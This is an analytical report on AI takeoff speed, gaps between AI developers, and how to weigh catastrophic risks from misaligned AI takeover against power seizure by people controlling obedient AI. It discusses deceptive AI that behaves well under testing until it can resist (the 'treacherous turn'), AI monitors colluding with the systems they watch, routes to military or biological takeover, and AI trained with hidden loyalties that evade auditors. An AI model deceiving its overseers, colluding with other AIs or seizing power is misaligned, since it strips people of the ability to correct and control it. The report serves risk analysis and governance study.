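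To turn the condition into a probability, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagined someone who is confident that the lag would be months while attacks and defences take days. With the probabilities they chose for this person, the chance of a single winner was at least 92 percent. In another example, the average lag was 15, the average attack time 30 and the average defence time 3, all in the same units, and the chance was about 0.3 percent. These figures show that the answer depends heavily on the inputs, and they are not forecasts. Nobody has good data on how long it would take one advanced AI to disable another.

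The simple model makes the strong assumptions that the first AI knows it is first and always attacks, that the AIs never strike a bargain, and that a finished defence protects against everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relaxed several of these. They found that an AI that weighs gains against losses will still usually attack, unless failure would be very bad for it. It becomes more likely to defend if it isn't sure it is ahead, or if it has many rivals, since it must then beat every one of them in time. If its chance against each of five rivals were 92 percent, and these chances were independent, its chance of beating them all would be about 66 percent. The chances wouldn't be independent, because an attack that is too slow for one rival is probably too slow for the others.

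They disagreed with Bostrom about whether the shape of takeoff matters. In an example they quoted, a project needs a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and a rival is six months behind. If the AI takes nine months to reach a crossover point and only three more to reach superintelligence, the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive advantage. In the simple model, the shape makes no difference, because an attack succeeds if it finishes in time and fails otherwise, regardless of how capable each side is. They acknowledged that the shape would matter if the odds of success depended on the two sides' relative strength.

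Bostrom seems closer to the truth, since a much more capable attacker should have better odds. Economists who study conflict often calculate the chance of winning from the ratio of the two sides' resources. In the simplest version, a side with x times its rival's resources wins with probability x/(x + 1). If strength were proportional to the efficiency of each side's AI, the three-month lead from Davidson's figures would give the leader a 56 percent chance of winning at the old pace and a 91 percent chance at ten times that pace.

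Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively preferred a world with many AIs. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner leaves humanity with a 10 percent chance, while a large population would include some AIs on humanity's side. They recognised that constant fighting among the AIs could undo this advantage. The argument also fails if developers all copy the same flawed training methods, because the AIs could then all be misaligned.

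### Current gaps between developers

The leading American companies' models perform similarly. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?", 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the latest index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth.

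*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far behind Kimi is. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. On a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, a publicly available Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so Kimi was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. If an 18-point gap corresponds to about three months, the three points between the American leaders correspond to roughly two weeks. This conversion between two indices is crude, but it suggests a lead of weeks rather than months.

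Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary more. In data through December 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In the summer of 2026 the gap seemed to be closing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

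Part of this swing comes from the tests. Kimi had ranked fourth in the world until Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the end of October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more questions that developers can't see in advance. Qi thought the new tests had exposed weaknesses that the old ones missed. A percentage gap is also hard to use in the lead calculation, because converting it into months requires knowing how quickly scores rise.

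Open-weight models are the best guide to the diffusion lag, since anyone with enough chips can run a model once its weights are public. Epoch AI found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag meant that they could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models could. If the doubling were ten times as fast, the same lag would mean tasks 256 times as long.

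The lag also varies by ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking and computer security than Epoch's general figure. A forecast about one dangerous ability should use the lag for that ability. The number of developers following the leader also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers, so an ability that reaches one follower may soon reach many.

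| Gap | Calendar time | Worth at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading US companies | About two weeks (very rough) | Five months |
| US to Chinese models, December 2026 | Three months on one index | 2.5 years |
| US to Chinese models, 2023–2025 average | Seven months | Nearly six years |
| Closed to open-weight models, general ability | Four months | Just over three years |
| Closed to open-weight models, cyber | Six to seven months | Five to six years |

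The right-hand column assumes that the calendar gaps stay the same during takeoff. Kokotajlo's correction is a reason to expect smaller gaps, and secrecy is a reason to expect larger ones.

### Why the published gaps may be wrong

Released models improve in jumps, so the measured gap depends partly on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods: comparing the follower with the first leading model that beat its score, comparing it with the last leading model below it, or fitting a smooth line through the scores. The first makes the gap look too small, since the leader passed the follower's level before releasing the better model. The second makes it look too large. Raschka used the first. His figure for Kimi also rose from 64 days when its weights came out to 93 days a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

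Epoch AI found that the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on its index. The leading score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate, 8 points would take nearly seven months instead of four. Progress may have been faster than the trend in 2026, or the difference may come from jumps in the leading score.

Followers can also do better on familiar tests than on new ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

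Unreleased models could cause a bigger error. Raschka noted that companies may have reached a given score privately before releasing anything. If the leader uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while its rival releases immediately, a public gap of three months is a real gap of seven. During takeoff, the internal model does the AI research. The leader would also have good reason to stop releasing its best systems, since every release helps rivals copy them. The public gap could then stay flat or shrink while the real one grew.

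Rivals often copy a model by *distillation*, which means training their own model on its answers. Qi described American companies' efforts to limit this, which would force followers to rely more on their own chips, data and ideas. Past lags of a few months partly reflect how quickly others could learn from commercially available models, so they may be a poor guide to a takeoff in which the leader doesn't sell access to its models.

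Theft has the opposite effect, because a spy who steals the leader's model weights can erase in a day a lead worth years of progress at the old pace. The thief then has a model as capable as the leader's. The gap may reopen, because a thief with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers. If the leader then advances at ten times the old pace and the thief at five times, after six months the leader will be ahead by 2.5 years of progress at the old pace.

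## Weighing misalignment when takeoff is fast and one project leads

If one project gets several years' worth of progress ahead of the rest, its AI will have no equal for a while. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the default outcome could well be human extinction. He reasoned that the first superintelligent AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage and need not care about people, since high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. It would also have a reason to take the resources people need to survive, since more resources help with almost any goal. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz's (2017) map of the book's argument, Bostrom also thought that restricting the AI would be unreliable, because it would probably see workarounds that we had missed. That leaves the choice of its goals as the only real protection.

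The current version of the argument is *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky has worked for most of his career. In it, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

Neither work sets out to rank misalignment against other dangers from AI. To get a ranking, we need something like this:

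1. The methods that keep weaker AI systems in line fail when abilities jump.
2. A fast takeoff leaves no time to find the faults and fix them.
3. No rival AI is strong enough to check the leader's AI.
4. One failure is enough, because the leader's AI can take over if it tries.
5. Outsiders have neither the time nor the access to misuse AI of comparable power.

The first four premises raise the risk from misalignment itself, while the fifth raises only its share of the total risk, by making misuse less likely. Suppose misalignment has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other sources add up to another 20 percent, so misalignment makes up half the total. If the other sources fall to 5 percent, its share rises to 80 percent, even though misalignment is no more dangerous than before.

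### Whether alignment survives a jump in ability

Developers train today's AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. MIRI expects this to fail once an AI's plans are too complicated for people to judge. It also thinks that training shapes what an AI does without reliably determining its goals. Natural selection, for instance, favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to nutritious food until they invented junk food.

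Testing might catch a bad goal before it does any harm, but passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment the better a misaligned AI can pretend. In what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour is the best way to gain freedom and power, then stops once nobody can resist it. Suppose a new AI has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, and an aligned one always passes. A pass then cuts the chance of misalignment to 17 percent if a misaligned AI passes 20 percent of the time, but only to 49 percent if it passes 95 percent of the time.

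Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that Bostrom's book relies on a sudden jump in AI abilities for three claims: that a single AI would gain a decisive advantage, that alignment can't be solved by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. If abilities grow gradually, we should first see AI systems that try to deceive people and do it badly. MIRI agrees that early systems are bad at deceit but takes little comfort from this, because it thinks some observers wrongly conclude that the behaviour is harmless, and that training an AI to stop having suspicious thoughts may only make those thoughts harder to detect.

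Good behaviour can never count for much as evidence against the treacherous turn argument. Anyone who fully accepts the argument has to estimate the chance of misalignment from general views about how training works, rather than from a takeoff forecast.

A fast takeoff could still happen in small steps. If takeoff lasts two months and each round of improvement takes a week, there will be about nine new systems, each perhaps only moderately better than the last. Developers could compare each system with its predecessor, but they would have only a week to understand a fault, retrain the system and check that the fault was gone. In a slow takeoff, a company might instead train one enormous new model every two years, which would leave plenty of time to fix faults but make each step large.

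AI could do much of the checking. If it made safety research ten times faster, two months of work would equal 20 months at the old pace. But MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence. It also doubts that anyone could find enough human experts who can tell a good solution from a fatal one. Evaluation seems to be the crux, because AI-written safety proposals are of little use if nobody can tell which ones work.

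MIRI also thinks that solving alignment could take several generations of researchers. On that view even a ten-year takeoff would be far too short, so MIRI's very high estimate depends little on takeoff being fast. Someone who thinks alignment needs two years of careful work should care much more about takeoff speed.

### When an AI would choose to take over

An AI with bad goals might still decide that rebellion was not worth the risk. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what this decision depends on. He first notes that the AI must make and follow plans, and must care about results far enough ahead to use the power it gains. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes would gain little from taking over the world.

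If the AI meets these conditions, it compares its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. Carlsmith describes the comparison in words, but a simple formula captures most of it. The AI rebels if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Here p is the AI's chance of success, A is how much it values the power, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power. F is how bad failure would be for it, and S is how satisfied it would be if it kept to its role.

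Let A be 100, I be 20, F be 60 and S be 30. With even odds of success, rebellion is worth 10 to the AI, so it keeps to its role. It rebels only if its chance of success is above about 64 percent. At 99 percent, rebellion is worth nearly 79.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument depends on the unstated assumptions that takeover is very easy and that there are many ways to do it. If success is that easy, the AI doesn't need to weigh what would happen if it failed. Having many options also makes its scruples matter much less, since an AI that won't kill anyone, for example, can look for a plan that doesn't involve killing. On those assumptions, the AI will attempt takeover if it even slightly prefers having the world to keeping its present job.

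A fast takeoff with one leader could increase the risk from misalignment in two ways, by making a takeover attempt more likely to succeed and by making the AI more likely to try. If takeover is hard, a slightly misaligned AI may never attempt it, and developers have more ways to discourage it, such as making failure more likely through better monitoring or giving the AI better alternatives. Carlsmith complains that people focus too much on the extremes, where either the AI can be trusted with any amount of power or it couldn't do harm whatever it wanted. Societies, for example, limit crime both by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong.

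If takeover is easy, a president or chief executive with an obedient superintelligence would have less reason to fear failure, just as a misaligned AI would. Easy takeover is therefore not by itself a reason to give misalignment more weight than a human seizure of power.

### Weaker AIs as a check on the leader's

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage after a very fast takeoff. The leading project would still have its earlier AIs, which by then could have spent months improving the project's computer security and testing its monitoring. Other projects' AIs would be getting stronger too. Nobody knows how one superintelligence would fare against huge numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

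The advantage may also depend on surprise. In a discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, Paul Christiano imagined a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources suddenly controlling 90 percent of what matters because AI research had become far more valuable. If the change were slow, others would adjust. He thought they would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than to let it take theirs.

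Using AIs to check another AI can fail in two ways. The checkers might join the AI they are supposed to watch, or each might separately stop working for people. Shared training methods make both failures more likely. If two AIs each have a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, and the chances are independent, there is a 4 percent chance that both are misaligned. If misalignment could only come from a flaw they share, that chance is 20 percent.

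Having a single leader therefore matters in a less obvious way than the third premise suggests. The leading company can still use many AIs to check any one of them, but they are likely to share its flaws, whereas a rival company might have trained its AI differently. Carlsmith thinks we may well avoid a world in which one AI could overpower everyone, but he is less hopeful about avoiding one in which our safety depends on several powerful AIs not turning against us, together or separately.

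### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) breaks the path from superintelligence to catastrophe into six conditions. He calls a catastrophe "fast" if it happens within minutes to a couple of weeks after a superintelligent AI first exists. A takeoff can therefore be fast in this report's sense and still lead to a catastrophe that is slow in Luuk's.

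| | Condition | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **T1** | A superintelligent AI exists | None, since Luuk starts here |
| **T2** | It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe | Developers keep dangerous knowledge away from it |
| **T3** | If it doesn't, it learns the rest quickly | Physical experiments take time |
| **T4** | It quickly turns knowledge into control | Separate approvals, physical keys, isolated systems |
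| **T5** | Knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe | None, once it has both |
| **T6** | That ability quickly goes to catastrophic use | Alignment, in Luuk's account |

Together these are enough for a fast catastrophe if either T2 or T3 holds. Luuk describes three cases. A dangerous system, such as a weapon, may already exist behind a weak barrier. The AI may be able to do everything it needs by computer, where it can learn very quickly by trial and error. Or it may have to invent something physical, in which case Luuk expects T3 to fail because experiments are slow.

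He tested this with a simulation in which agents look for useful discoveries, some of which open the way to others. An agent's intelligence is β, its chance of picking the best available experiment instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the available experiments would be useful, it picks a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. The superintelligent agent then finds useful experiments 1.7 times as fast when half would be useful, and 6.2 times as fast when one in twenty would be. Under this formula, its advantage never exceeds nine times, the ratio of the two values of β, however rare useful experiments become.

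Luuk's time units are arbitrary. If a test on a computer takes an hour and a physical one takes 100 hours, the average times to make every available discovery are:

| | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 hours | 11 hours |
| Digital, with approval delays | 146 hours | 52 hours |
| Physical | One year | Six weeks |
| Physical, with approval delays | 14 months | 11 weeks |

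Approval delays slow the superintelligent agent proportionally more than a less capable one, because it wasted so little time without them. This supports Luuk's advice to put people and physical steps between AI systems and anything critical. If takeoff is fast, these barriers have to be in place beforehand, since nobody could limit a running system's intelligence faster than it improves.

The cap on the benefit of intelligence is less convincing, because it follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. His agents can only choose well from a list, so they can't design one experiment to answer twenty questions. Testing time stays fixed, though Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could shorten it. Six weeks is also not much time for governments to respond.

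The last condition, T6, matters most for ranking risks. Luuk asks whether the ability gets "misused" and calls this the alignment problem, but an obedient AI whose owner orders an attack would also satisfy T6. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the other conditions hold. If they do, there is a 20 percent chance that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe and a 5 percent chance that an obedient one does so on orders. The overall risk is then 6 percent from misaligned AI and 1.5 percent from obedient AI. If faster progress doubles the 30 percent to 60, both risks double, to 12 percent and 3 percent, but misalignment still accounts for 80 percent of the total.

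### Who else could cause the catastrophe

Takeoff speed and the number of leading projects affect the shares only if they change who can meet that last condition. Under the premise about outsiders, a terrorist group could not meet it, because it could not get AI as powerful as the leader's before takeoff ended.

That is probably right about comparable AI, unless the group steals it. But outsiders may not need comparable AI. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous however far ahead the leader is, unless the leader's AI protects everyone else. A fast takeoff mainly shortens the time in which this can happen. If misuse of publicly available AI had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk would be under 0.2 percent over a two-month takeoff and almost 10 percent over ten years. The risk continues after takeoff unless whoever or whatever is then in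 control stops it.

A fast takeoff with one leading project also doesn't rule out misuse by the project's own staff or government, who have all the access they need, or a war started by another state that fears the leader. Adamczewski points out that the arguments about misuse and great-power war don't depend on a sudden jump in AI ability, but such a jump wouldn't necessarily remove those risks. Misalignment is the dominant risk only if insiders are unlikely to abuse their position and rivals are unlikely to attack, and a forecast of a fast takeoff with one leader doesn't establish either condition.

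### Steckler's doubts about seizing military power

The premise that one failure is enough holds only if a superintelligent AI could beat the world's armed forces. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that this is much harder than people in AI safety tend to think. He used to command a company in the US military with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and he says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid.

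In his view, an AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten military leaders into standing down. Taking over existing weapons would require armed forces to have handed them over to AI. But the US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which is usually not connected to the internet. Even most drones with AI features need people to launch them. The military also adopts new technology slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the system for commanding nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

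Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one obstacle, but he relies on what he calls "compounding unlikelihood". If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of working, the whole plan has about a 3 percent chance.

MIRI replies, in effect, that the AI can try many plans and needs only one to work. Ten independent plans with a 3 percent chance each would give it about a 26 percent chance overall. But real plans wouldn't be independent, and one failed attempt could expose the AI and ruin the others. Neither calculation is very informative until someone specifies the steps and how the plans depend on one another.

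A better reply is that the AI could avoid fighting the military. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if someone or something directed it to that end. MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour engineered microbes or tiny machines, which can spread and multiply much faster than anyone could build tanks. Locking and guarding military equipment such as helicopters would not protect people from a pathogen. However, the AI would still have to get the pathogen right, so Luuk's point about slow experiments applies here too.

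In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, Kokotajlo suggested another way an AI could get around the military. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards and large numbers of local allies. He thought an AI takeover might similarly look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Human crews would still fly the helicopters, so no army would have to hand its weapons over to machines. The comparison is imperfect because European diseases contributed heavily to the conquests, and the AI would have to control its allies after they won.

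Steckler's objection is strongest as a point about timing. If the AI has to wait five years for armies to automate, a three-month lead is far too short, because rival AIs will appear first and there will no longer be a single leader. Defenders of the takeover scenario therefore need a route that takes weeks or months, or some way for the AI to hold its rivals back. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI would be slow to spread. Steckler's examples do come from a military that had no superhuman help with reform, but replacing thousands of aircraft and ships takes more than good advice.

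How much Steckler's argument reduces the estimated risk also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. It supports lowering the estimated chance of a permanent takeover much more than the chance of mass death. An AI that killed a tenth of humanity with a pathogen and was then defeated would still have caused a catastrophe. Steckler himself thinks poorly controlled AI in military hands is a large and immediate threat.

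### If alignment proves easy

MIRI thinks it makes no difference whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a private company builds superintelligence, because none of them could control it. If alignment turns out to be easy, who builds it matters more than almost anything else.

Experts disagree widely about how likely alignment is to fail, so people who expect the same kind of takeoff can still have very different priorities. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe was probably between 10 and 90 percent. Suppose two people both expect a fast takeoff with one leader, and both put the risk from all other sources at a combined 5 percent. If one of them puts the risk from misalignment at 45 percent, misalignment makes up 90 percent of the total risk. If the other puts it at 1 percent, it makes up about 17 percent.

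The other sources probably wouldn't stay at 5 percent either. Someone who wants to take over a country with AI needs AI that follows their orders, so successful alignment makes that plan more practical. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence gives people, including the ability to create dangerous technologies more easily, whether or not it goes rogue. He thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also thinks much alignment work speeds up the development of the dangerous abilities.

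Aligned superintelligence would also help people deal with some of these dangers. But Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some problems will arrive before superintelligence does, and that agreements to share power are feasible only before the intelligence explosion. A project that is far ahead has much less reason to sign one.

If alignment is easy and failures come mainly from carelessness, having one project far ahead could make misalignment less likely, because only one developer has to get alignment right. If fifty developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of carelessly building a misaligned AI, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one of them would do so, though that AI might do little damage in a world full of aligned ones.

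## Weighing seizure of power by a small group

A lead big enough for a misaligned AI to take over would also be big enough for the people who control an obedient AI to seize power. A fast takeoff gives everyone else less time to notice what a chief executive or head of state is doing, and makes them less likely to have AI good enough to stop it. The simple mapping leaves out this risk for a fast takeoff with one project far ahead, listing only misalignment there and seizure of power under slower takeoffs.

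*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, explains how a small group might seize power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could do their jobs without refusing. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible cases begin with someone who wants much less power than a ruler has, and that one possible motive is a belief that holding back would lead to a global catastrophe.

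### Loyal workers, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most direct way to seize power is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario from the report, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for which comes first when the two conflict.

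A coup could succeed with only part of the army automated, because it can take very few troops if the rest stay out. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Coups are rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers there expect one another to refuse to take part. Robots that put the leader's orders first would remove that protection.

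This method depends more on how quickly armies and governments adopt AI than on how quickly AI improves. An army that needs five years to automate even a few units won't do it during a two-month takeoff, so a slow takeoff may be more dangerous in this respect. The leader's margin matters mainly because it affects whether armies can buy AI from several independent suppliers, a safeguard proposed by Davidson and colleagues. This is only practical if several suppliers are good enough.

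A chief executive could also make AI systems secretly loyal to him while they appear to serve whoever buys them. Once AI does the company's research, he could order it to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Eventually, armies and ministries would be using systems that would side with him in a coup. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that doing this to a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

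A fast takeoff makes it easier to plant hidden loyalties in AI systems, because humans might not study any generation closely if a new one appears every week. If the leading company is far ahead, the loyalties are also harder to find, because outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company. The loyalties could then go unused for years while armies automate, so a coup long after takeoff could result from ones planted during a few weeks of it.

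The last method requires only access to AI that nobody else has. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 for 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers, and its executives might be the only people able to use them without restrictions. They could use these workers for weapons development, hacking, propaganda or finding loopholes in a constitution.

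The advantage of exclusive access depends heavily on both the speed of AI progress and the developer's lead over rivals. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, which is nine times the recent pace. At that pace, a model that a company kept to itself for three months would put its executives more than two years ahead of the public. In a slow takeoff, the same delay would give them a much smaller advantage, and rivals would be more likely to have similar models.

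Exclusive access to advanced AI could also help someone seize power before the army has automated anything. In one of the report's scenarios, a company builds a huge industrial base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones. This scenario is the least convincing part of the argument if takeoff lasts only weeks, because factories take time to build however good the designs are. A sitting president would find it easier to seize power, since he already commands an army and could use AI to win elections, take opponents to court and justify emergency powers.

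### From one country to the world

Steckler's doubts about AI defeating the world's armed forces apply less to a coup, because a coup needs to succeed in only one country. But a coup in one country is a smaller disaster. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so a coup there would not necessarily meet Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, which is harm to around a tenth of humanity.

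It could meet that threshold if the country went on to dominate the others. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a state with superintelligence might do this by stopping other countries from building powerful AI, by developing weapons that change the balance of power as much as nuclear weapons did, or by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a coup in the leading country. If that country has a 20 percent chance of dominating the world, the chance that the coup's leaders come to rule the world is 2 percent. If a fast takeoff raises the chance of dominance to 70 percent, the risk rises to 7 percent, even though a coup is no more likely.

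The relevant margin for this step is between countries. Competition among one country's companies makes it harder for one chief executive to seize power, but it protects less against a head of state who can give orders to all those companies.

### The cost of keeping companies level

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. After a fast takeoff, the leading company's AI might be so much stronger than everyone else's that nothing else could defend against it. The police and the army would then depend on the company whose power they were supposed to limit. Cotra writes that if the company's AI were loyal to its chief executive, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the entire government.

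One remedy would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra points out that this conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, because a tighter race leaves less slack for work on alignment and control. Keeping the companies exactly level would also be hard.

The conflict is less severe if the leader uses its lead to do safety work. If a company that is six months ahead stops for four months to check its AI before building the next system, and its rivals keep going, its lead shrinks to two months. With research moving at ten times the old pace, that cuts the eventual gap in ability from five years of progress at the old pace to 20 months. The worst case is a company that argues for a large lead on safety grounds and then keeps the lead without doing the safety work. Whether anyone can make the leader use its lead for safety may therefore matter as much as the size of the lead.

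Cotra prefers two other measures, both of which would need a third party to check compliance. The first would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally. This would end exclusive access to the best models, although a rich company could still run far more copies than its customers could. It would also give dangerous abilities to outsiders and let rivals train their own models on those models' answers.

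Her other measure would require companies to train AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training it otherwise. But Davidson and colleagues warn that such an AI could still follow legal but harmful orders, possibly including an order to make the next AI secretly loyal. Someone with exclusive access to better AI could also use it to search for a legal argument that would persuade the army's AI to join a coup.

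In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, as The Information reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Long Yue's article *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* ("Altman sets out three 'endgame paths' for AI") summarises them:

- An international agency enforces safety standards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Altman favours this one.
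- The main AI companies merge, or pool their results in a body like the physics laboratory CERN, which supplies new models to the countries that take part.
- The first company whose AI can improve itself uses the resulting wealth to take computing power away from everyone else, or to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

Altman called the last option terrible and said he had included it only for completeness. He said the other two would require a great deal of coordination and that OpenAI could not concede any advantage to its competitors. If every leading company reasons this way and takeoff is fast, one of them could become able to carry out the last option even though none wanted it. A merger would avoid the race but leave only one project. Davidson and colleagues advise governments against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

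### Presidents and chief executives

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who doubts either assumption has to reduce the figure before comparing it with an estimate for misalignment.

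National leaders play a part in more than half of the 23 percent. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third of the total. nonplus thinks these are less likely mainly because the company's own government can notice the growing threat and is strong enough to step in.

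These numbers are mostly judgement. They combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can show whether the author's beliefs are consistent, but it adds no independent evidence. The ranges are wide, so the ordering of the routes is probably more useful than the exact percentages.

Even the ordering may depend on takeoff speed. Antitrust cases and new laws often take years, so they would be of little use to a government in a takeoff lasting months. The government could still send police to a data centre in an afternoon, but only if someone in charge understood in time what the company could do. A fast takeoff with one company far ahead should therefore make the company-only routes more likely. A slow takeoff gives an autocracy more time to overtake the democracies, although theft could let it catch up during a fast one.

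*AGI and World Government*, also from Forethought, puts more weight on the risk from companies. It tentatively prefers a government to lead the first AGI project, because nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. By default, a private company's AGI would follow either the chief executive or the company's governance rules, and the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. But if most of the risk involves heads of government, putting one in charge of the only leading project could increase the overall risk. A government-led project makes more sense if it also answers to a legislature and courts that the head of government can't overrule.

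One of Cotra's readers thought governments would probably nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, before any company could overpower a state. Nationalisation would give the executive branch a great deal of control over what the most advanced AI systems are trained to value, so it would change who might seize power without removing the danger.

### When better alignment increases the danger

A coup that relies on AI needs AI that follows orders, so success at alignment can make a coup easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this problem for AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. Misaligned AGI may take over for its own ends. If the AGI is aligned, the people who control it could take over instead, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone can be trusted with that much power. They count a takeover by the controllers as misuse, which is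 a broader definition than the one used here.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff whose size depends on the circumstances, and they don't think disaster is certain either way. They argue that some forms of alignment could in principle avoid the tradeoff, but they think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely by making AI more useful to whoever gives the orders. They see good governance as essential, along with methods that limit what an AI can do whatever its aims are.

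A simple formula shows when the tradeoff makes alignment a bad bargain. Let a be the chance that the leading AI is obedient, m the chance that it takes over if it isn't, and h the chance that its controllers use it to seize power if it is. The combined risk is:

(1 − a)m + ah

Suppose m is 50 percent and h is 10 percent. If better alignment raises a from 50 to 90 percent, the risk from misalignment falls from 25 to 5 percent, and the risk from the controllers rises from 5 to 9 percent. The total risk falls from 30 to 14 percent, even though the controllers are now the larger risk. Better alignment increases the total only if h is greater than m, that is, if the controllers would be more likely to seize power than a misaligned AI would.

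This calculation treats both takeovers as equally bad. Someone who thinks human rulers would at least keep humanity alive should give more weight to m, while someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than extinction should give more weight to h.

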